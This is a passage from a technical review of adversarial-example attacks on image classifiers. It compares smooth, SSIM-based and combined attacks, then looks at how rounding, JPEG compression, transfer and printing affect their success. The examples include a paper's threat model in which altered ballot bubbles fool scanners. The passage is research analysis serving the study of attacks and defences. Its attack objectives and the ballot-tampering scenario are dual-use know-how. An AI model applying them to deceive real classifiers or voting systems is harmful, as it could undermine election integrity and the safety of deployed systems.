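*Smooth Adversarial Examples* keeps the L2 norm and restricts the pattern of the perturbation. Noise is easiest to see in smooth areas, so the perturbation should be smooth where the picture is. The method links each pixel to its neighbours and gives a link more weight if the two pixels have similar colours. The obvious next step is to add a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

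μ · Σ wᵢⱼ · ‖δᵢ − δⱼ‖²

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between pixels i and j, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full version also rescales δ according to each pixel's total link weight.) Two similar neighbours then have to change by similar amounts, while the perturbation can still jump at an edge. But each link is local, so the penalty would need many passes through the network to smooth a large area. The paper therefore makes smoothness a condition. The attack searches over an unrestricted pattern z and applies a smoothing filter S at every step:

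minimise λ · ‖S(z)‖₂² + loss(x + S(z), y)

The table shows mean L2 distortions, with success rates in brackets:

| Attack | MNIST | ImageNet, Inception v3 | ImageNet, ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.49 (100%) | 4.91 (99%) | 9.84 (99%) |
| Smooth Carlini-Wagner | 1.97 (100%) | 3.00 (99%) | 5.99 (98%) |
| L2 PGD | 1.71 (100%) | 1.80 (100%) | 3.63 (100%) |
| Smooth L2 PGD | 3.36 (97%) | 2.10 (96%) | 4.80 (93%) |

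Smoothing reduced Carlini-Wagner's distortion by 21% to 39%, which the paper calls surprising. The ordinary attack can also produce every smooth perturbation, so if it had found the true minimum, smoothing could not have reduced the distortion further. The improvement therefore shows how far this run of the ordinary attack was from the minimum, probably because of its settings, and not a benefit of smoothness itself. With PGD, as expected, smoothing raised the distortion somewhat and lowered the success rate.

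The paper's evidence about appearance comes from a filter that exaggerates local contrast, and it reports no perceptual score or viewer ratings. In the printed example, the filter makes the noise from several popular attacks obvious, but the smooth perturbation stays invisible. The smooth image in that example has a higher L2 distortion than the Carlini-Wagner image, although smooth images have lower distortion on average. This suggests that visibility depends on the pattern of a perturbation as well as its size, but the example is only one photograph.

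Smoothness can also make an attack fail more often. Smooth Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 75% of images against an Inception v3 network adversarially trained with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 95% for the ordinary version. The two attacks had nearly equal mean distortions.

### Attacks based on structural similarity

SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. In the form that Hameed and György use, it is a product of two factors:

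SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) · (2·cov + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂)

Here μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the two images, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and cov is their covariance. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable. Brightening every pixel equally lowers only the first factor. Random noise mainly lowers the second, and lowers it more if the picture has little contrast. Ignoring C₂, noise with a tenth of the picture's variance lowers the second factor to 0.95, and noise with the same variance as the picture lowers it to 0.67.

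Their attack combines the Carlini-Wagner loss with a minimum value for each factor, set at 0.99 on CIFAR-10. While an image is below a minimum, the corresponding penalty grows. The attack doesn't project the image back, so the minimums are soft limits, and some final images fall well below them. A binary search adjusts c, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the method keeps the successful image with the highest SSIM.

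Hameed and György compared the SSIM attack with PGD and with the elastic-net attack, an extension of Carlini-Wagner that minimises a mix of L1 and L2, but did not test the original Carlini-Wagner attack. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, PGD with a cap of 0.3 succeeded on 7% of digits, while the elastic-net and SSIM attacks succeeded on all or nearly all of them. Both still succeeded more than 80% of the time when only images with an SSIM of at least 0.8 were counted as successes.

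The elastic-net attack doesn't use SSIM, yet it matched the SSIM attack up to that threshold and did slightly better above it. Most of their advantage over PGD on MNIST must therefore come from something the two attacks share, such as having no cap on how much each pixel can change. SSIM mattered more for the worst images. In one example, two altered versions of a 3 have nearly identical L1, L2 and L-infinity distances from the original. The elastic-net version has an SSIM of 0.39 and is almost unrecognisable. The SSIM attack started from that image and produced the other version, which has an SSIM of 0.58 and is still easy to read.

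On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György also modified PGD without changing its distance or cap. Ordinary PGD returns the image from its last step, whereas their filtered version returns the successful image from any of the 20 steps that has the highest SSIM. Filtering raised the share of successful images with an SSIM of at least 0.8 by about 6 to 11 percentage points across three defended networks. Part of PGD's poor perceptual score thus comes from continuing after it has succeeded.

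The SSIM attack had a clearer advantage over the elastic-net attack on the strongest of the three defences. Its success rate was 10 percentage points higher at a minimum SSIM of 0.8 and 20 points higher at 0.9. However, the attack optimised SSIM, which was also used to score the results, and Hameed and György found visible changes even in some images with an SSIM above 0.95.

### DASH and a well-tuned Carlini-Wagner attack

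Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine ten existing attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner. At each stage, DASH runs all ten and takes a weighted average of their images, which becomes the input to the next stage. It learns the weights by minimising:

1.3 · (probability of the true class) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

They compared DASH with Carlini-Wagner, with the partly PGD-based AutoAttack and with AdvAD, a recent attack that borrows from diffusion models, a kind of image generator. These are the results against an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with SSIM on a scale of 0 to 100:

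| Attack | Success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.3% | 95.3 | 0.021 |
| AutoAttack | 73.2% | 87.5 | 0.026 |
| AdvAD | 61.3% | 83.5 | 0.027 |
| DASH | 97.6% | 93.9 | 0.013 |

Carlini-Wagner images have a higher SSIM than DASH images here, although only DASH optimises SSIM. The same is true on four of the seven networks that Nafi and colleagues tested. They had tuned Carlini-Wagner carefully and were surprised by how well it did. They attribute the result to the budget rule, because the Carlini-Wagner loss stops contributing once the network misclassifies the image, while DASH continues to lower the probability of the true class, which takes more distortion.

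AutoAttack's 73.2% success rate on one of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks implies a cap much larger than 8/255, because their best network remains 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. Nafi and colleagues tried several settings for each rival attack and reported the best. A larger cap would raise AutoAttack's success rate and lower its SSIM, so the table is weak evidence of how PGD-type images look at the usual setting.

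### Better scores without a perceptual distance

Changing only the pixel budget can also lower an attack's perceptual distance. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tested a PGD-type attack with an L1 budget on an ImageNet network. These attacks normally concentrate their changes on a few pixel values. Capping the change to each value at 4/255 reduced the success rate from 89.4% to 85.5% but cut the median LPIPS by 68%, from 0.0155 to 0.0049. DISTS, another distance based on a network's features, fell by 62%. A new perceptual attack should therefore have to beat a pixel attack with a well-chosen budget, not just the conventional one.

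*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the old and new attacks at many values of epsilon and compares their perceptual scores at equal success rates. If the new attack merely uses less distortion, its results will fall on the old attack's curve of perceptual score against success rate.

Dai and colleagues' own method keeps the L-infinity cap but adds a penalty, λ‖δ‖∞, on the largest change. Adding this penalty to a version of the iterated fast gradient sign method with momentum, at a cap of 16/255, lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and raised the success rate slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. The new attack also had lower LPIPS at equal success rates as epsilon varied from 2/255 to 32/255, so a smaller budget alone does not explain the improvement. The largest change usually still reached the cap, but Dai and colleagues think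 that fewer pixel values did, which would reduce visible speckle.

OPS, the strongest attack in the test, could match PGD's success rate with a cap much smaller than PGD's 16/255, and its images then scored better than PGD's. When both attacks used 16/255, PGD's images had the lower LPIPS, at 0.155 against 0.293, but PGD succeeded only 32% of the time and OPS 96%. These success rates are averages over eight networks, seven of which the attacks had not used to make the images.

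Which attack scores better can still depend on the metric. When Dai and colleagues penalised the L1 norm instead of the L-infinity norm, LPIPS worsened from 0.198 to 0.241, but NIQE, which measures an image's naturalness without using the original, improved from 10.4 to 7.7 (lower is better for both). They had no human ratings to show which version looks more realistic.

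## Tests on rounded, compressed, printed and transferred images

An adversarial image rarely reaches a classifier exactly as the attack produced it. It has to be saved as a file, and may then be compressed, printed or submitted to a different network. Each of these steps changes the image or the network that classifies it, and can undo the attack.

The further an attack pushes an image past the decision boundary, the more processing can weaken the perturbation before the attack fails. In the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size, the true class leads by 1. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation with κ = 0 removes exactly that lead, so it fails if processing weakens it at all. PGD with a cap of 8/255 removes 9.64, so its perturbation still works after losing 89% of its strength. Random noise of one grey level per value typically shifts the lead by only 0.02, which undoes the Carlini-Wagner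 attack about half the time and the PGD attack almost never.

PGD has spare margin when its cap is larger than the smallest change that would have worked. Against a defended network, some pictures need a change almost as large as the cap, so PGD has little margin on them. If a researcher searches for the smallest epsilon that succeeds, PGD has hardly any margin on any picture.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

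Both attacks treat pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores whole grey levels. Rounding removes any change of less than half a level and enlarges a change of 0.6 to a full level. The table applies this to two of Carlini and Wagner's mean L2 distortions on ImageNet, for colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. It assumes that the changes follow a bell curve and, in the last row, that the classifier is linear:

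| | Random target | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| RMS change before rounding, in grey levels | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Values that return to the original | 71% | 99.8% |
| RMS change after rounding, in grey levels | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Remaining effect on the score | 98% | 3% |

Rounding removes nearly all of the untargeted perturbation. It also removes most of the individual changes in the targeted perturbation, but the values that move a full level make up for nearly all of that loss. At κ = 0 the targeted attack still fails, because the rounded image gets only 98% of the way to the boundary.

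When rounding broke an attack, Carlini and Wagner repaired the image with a greedy search. Starting from the rounded image, they changed one pixel value at a time to another whole level until the attack worked again, and the search never failed. They add that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at an epsilon of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Rounding also rarely affects PGD with a cap of 8/255, because every value that reaches the cap has moved by a whole number of levels.

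### Choosing which way to round

In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) reviewed 25 papers on adversarial images from two 2019 computer vision conferences and found that 88% produced pixel values no ordinary image file can hold. A 2017 competition had explicitly let attackers feed such values to the network. Bonnet and colleagues object that an attacker may have a private copy of the network but still has to send the real one an image file. They point out that checking for whole-number pixel values would block most published attacks.

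They calculate that rounding shrinks a random perturbation on a picture of this size if its RMS change is below about 0.28 grey levels, and enlarges it otherwise. Their remedy is to choose the direction of rounding for each value. If the attack changed a value by 0.4 grey levels, the final change e can be 0 or 1, and the method picks whichever gives the lower value of

e² + λ · g · e

where g is the rate at which the true class's lead grows as the pixel value rises. Ordinary rounding would always choose 0. This rule chooses 1 if λg is below −1, that is, if brightening the pixel hurts the true class enough to justify the extra distortion. A binary search then finds the smallest λ for which the picture still fools the network, which took at most 18 passes through the network on ImageNet.

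Bonnet and colleagues tested L2 versions of both attacks. For PGD, they searched for the smallest epsilon that succeeded on each image. Ordinary rounding ruined both attacks. With the new rounding method, both kept nearly all of their success at a given distortion, and the difference between them became tiny.

Four of their printed examples show PGD images for an ordinary network and for an adversarially trained one. The figures are RMS changes in grey levels:

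| Photograph | Ordinary network, simple rounding | Ordinary network, chosen rounding | Defended network, simple rounding | Defended network, chosen rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23 (fails) | 0.32 | 7.16 (fails) | 6.91 |
| Baseball | 0.31 (fails) | 0.51 | 9.84 (fails) | 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.33 (fails) | 0.42 | 9.09 (works) | 8.79 |
| School bus | 0.33 (fails) | 0.45 | 12.06 (fails) | 11.82 |

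All the images with chosen rounding succeed as attacks. The failures on the defended network are more surprising, because those perturbations are plainly visible and many times larger than the rounding error. Three out of four still failed because the search had stopped just past the boundary. Fragility therefore depends on how far past the boundary the image lies, and a visible perturbation can be as fragile as an invisible one.

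### Pictures that people miss and software detects

A valid file that looks clean may still not pass for an ordinary photograph if software examines it. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, borrowed detectors from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. They attacked EfficientNet-b0, an undefended ImageNet network, using up to 200 steps per picture, and made sure that every result was a valid image. The last column shows how many adversarial images the best detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of the originals:

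| Attack | Success | RMS change in grey levels | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 89.7% | 0.74 | 93.5% |
| L2 PGD, smallest successful cap | 88.0% | 0.22 | 93.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.7% | 0.25 | 94.5% |
| DDN | 83.2% | 0.48 | 94.8% |

The RMS figures are converted from the mean L2 distortions. They are again almost equal for PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Since a whole-number change is at least one grey level, an RMS change of 0.22 means PGD altered no more than about 5% of the values. The detector was trained only on images from the fast gradient sign method, but it recognised images with much smaller changes just as well.

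Bonnet and colleagues then rounded the PGD images to put the changes where steganography would hide a message. The RMS change rose from 0.22 to 0.60 grey levels, but detection fell from 93.3% to 20.7%. They judged the added distortion invisible even in the worst examples that got past the detector. The larger perturbation was therefore more likely to pass as natural, though retraining the detector on such images could change this.

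### JPEG compression

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, one for each pattern in a set that runs from coarse to fine. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 52 becomes 50. If an attack raises the coefficient to 54, it still rounds to 50 and the change disappears, but if the attack raises it to 56, it rounds to 60 and the change grows. In photographs, most fine-pattern coefficients are near zero, so they usually still round to zero after a small perturbation.

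*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small perturbations from the fast gradient sign method but not larger ones. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) tested JPEG compression on CIFAR-10 against DeepFool, which, like Carlini-Wagner, aims for the smallest successful change. DeepFool's success rate dropped most steeply between no compression and quality 100, the mildest setting. JPEG does little more than round at that setting, so this is close to a test of rounding. Carlini-Wagner images with κ = 0 should be about as fragile.

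Capped attacks hold out longer. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compressed adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by different amounts. The table shows the network's accuracy afterwards, with caps in grey levels. The first column is the error that compression added, converted from PSNR to an RMS change:

| Compression error | Fast gradient sign, cap 5 | Fast gradient sign, cap 20 | Iterated version, cap 15 |
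|---|---|---|---|
| 7 grey levels | 36.9% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 grey levels | 50.2% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 14 grey levels | 49.9% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 18 grey levels | 37.9% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

A compression error of 7 grey levels barely weakened the iterated attack, and accuracy peaked only when that error was about as large as the perturbation. The single-step attack did worse under the mildest compression despite its higher cap of 20, presumably because it had gained less margin. In two of the three columns, the heaviest compression lowered accuracy again because it had begun to damage the picture's content.

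None of these experiments asked viewers to look at the compressed pictures, so they don't show whether JPEG's blockiness at stronger compression settings hides the attack's noise from a person. An attacker who expects compression can build a smooth approximation of JPEG into the Carlini-Wagner objective. The attack then searches for the smallest change that works after compression, which is normally larger than the smallest change that works without it.

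### What a higher kappa buys and costs

Raising κ, the logit margin the Carlini-Wagner attack has to reach, also adds a safety margin directly. Carlini and Wagner tested this by training two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, making adversarial digits for the first and testing them on the second. The transfer success rate rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, reaching 100% took a κ of 40. This gave them a second way to break the defence, without gradients from the distilled network.

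They publish no distortions for these settings. As a rough estimate, take the earlier example of a gap of 10 logits that closes at a steady rate, where the perturbation has to be (10 + κ)/10 times as long as at κ = 0. The table applies this factor to the published means for random targets:

| κ | Length relative to κ = 0 | MNIST, RMS grey levels | ImageNet, RMS grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 0.5 |
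| 20 | 3 | 48 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 5 | 80 | 2.4 |

On these assumptions, an MNIST digit at κ = 40 has more distortion than PGD can produce at its usual cap of 0.3, or 76.5 grey levels. The higher κ makes the attack more reliable, but its distortion is no longer small. On an undefended ImageNet network, the distortion starts at half a grey level, so the same factor of five would raise it to 2.5 grey levels, still less than in a PGD image that fills a cap of 4/255. Whether a high κ spoils the picture therefore depends mostly on how much distortion the attack needed at first.

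The estimate also suggests that an attack needs more distortion when the attacker has no access to the network. Attacking the distilled MNIST network directly took a mean L2 norm of 2.2, whereas the transferred digits at κ = 40 would have a norm of about 8.8.

Two MNIST networks of the same design are an easy case for transfer, and a margin on one network doesn't guarantee success on a very different one. In Dai and colleagues' ImageNet test, PGD images with a distortion cap of 16/255 succeeded only 32% of the time across eight networks, though PGD had presumably pushed them far past the decision boundary of the network it attacked.

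### Printed ballots

Printing is a harsher test than compression. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In its attack scenario, a compromised printing company prints a bubble that looks empty to the voter but that the scanner's classifier labels as marked. The researchers trained six classifiers on images of 40 by 50 pixels and did not test any vendor's system.

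The attack was Auto-PGD with an L-infinity cap. When the loss was cross-entropy, the gradient often rounded to zero, as it had with defensive distillation, so the attack had no direction to follow. One network appeared to be 64% accurate even at a cap of 255/255, which lets the attacker turn any bubble into any other. Its accuracy fell to zero when the loss was the gap between logits.

Mahmood and colleagues then printed the altered bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them and passed them through a noise-removing network before classification. A laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, so even unaltered bubbles came back darker and noisier. The table shows the share of 500 empty bubbles that each classifier still read as empty:

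| Classifier | 8/255, digital | 8/255, printed | 16/255, digital | 16/255, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 0% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT | 100% | 97.4% | 0% | 13.6% |
| Twins | 0% | 84.2% | 0% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 98.4% | 0% | 96.2% |
| SimpleCNN | 45.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At 16/255 the digital attack fooled all six classifiers every time, but after printing it worked reliably on only two. The linear classifier is a poor example because it misclassified 15% of the unaltered bubbles after scanning. More distortion did not always make the attack more effective. Twins stayed at about 84% for every cap from 4/255 to 64/255, and SimpleCNN was still 100% accurate at 64/255.

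A low success rate can be enough to change an election result. In the study's example, a candidate who trails by two percentage points ends up half a point ahead if the altered bubble fools the scanner on 10% of ballots. The example assumes that 12% of voters leave the race blank, and that 30% of voters whose ballots appear to have two votes submit them anyway. The attacker can also print one successful bubble on every ballot, although each scan adds new noise.

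The researchers treat changes of up to 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and changes of 16/255 as unnoticeable in print. The higher limit for print is plausible, because the printer's dots partly hide the perturbation and the voter has no clean digital copy for comparison. But the researchers based both limits on their own judgement after looking at examples. People who had seen what to look for spotted more than 80% of altered bird photographs at 8/255, and the blank paper inside a bubble hides changes less well than feathers or leaves do.

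The bubbles need to look natural on paper, so a proper test would give voters printed ballots and ask whether any bubble looked odd. It would also need an attack that accounts for the printer, since this one used only the classifier's weights and ignored both the printing and the noise removal. The experiment did not include the original Carlini-Wagner attack. At κ = 0, that attack's bubbles would probably have failed more often than these. Nobody has measured how high κ would have to be for them to still work after printing, or whether they would still look empty at that κ.
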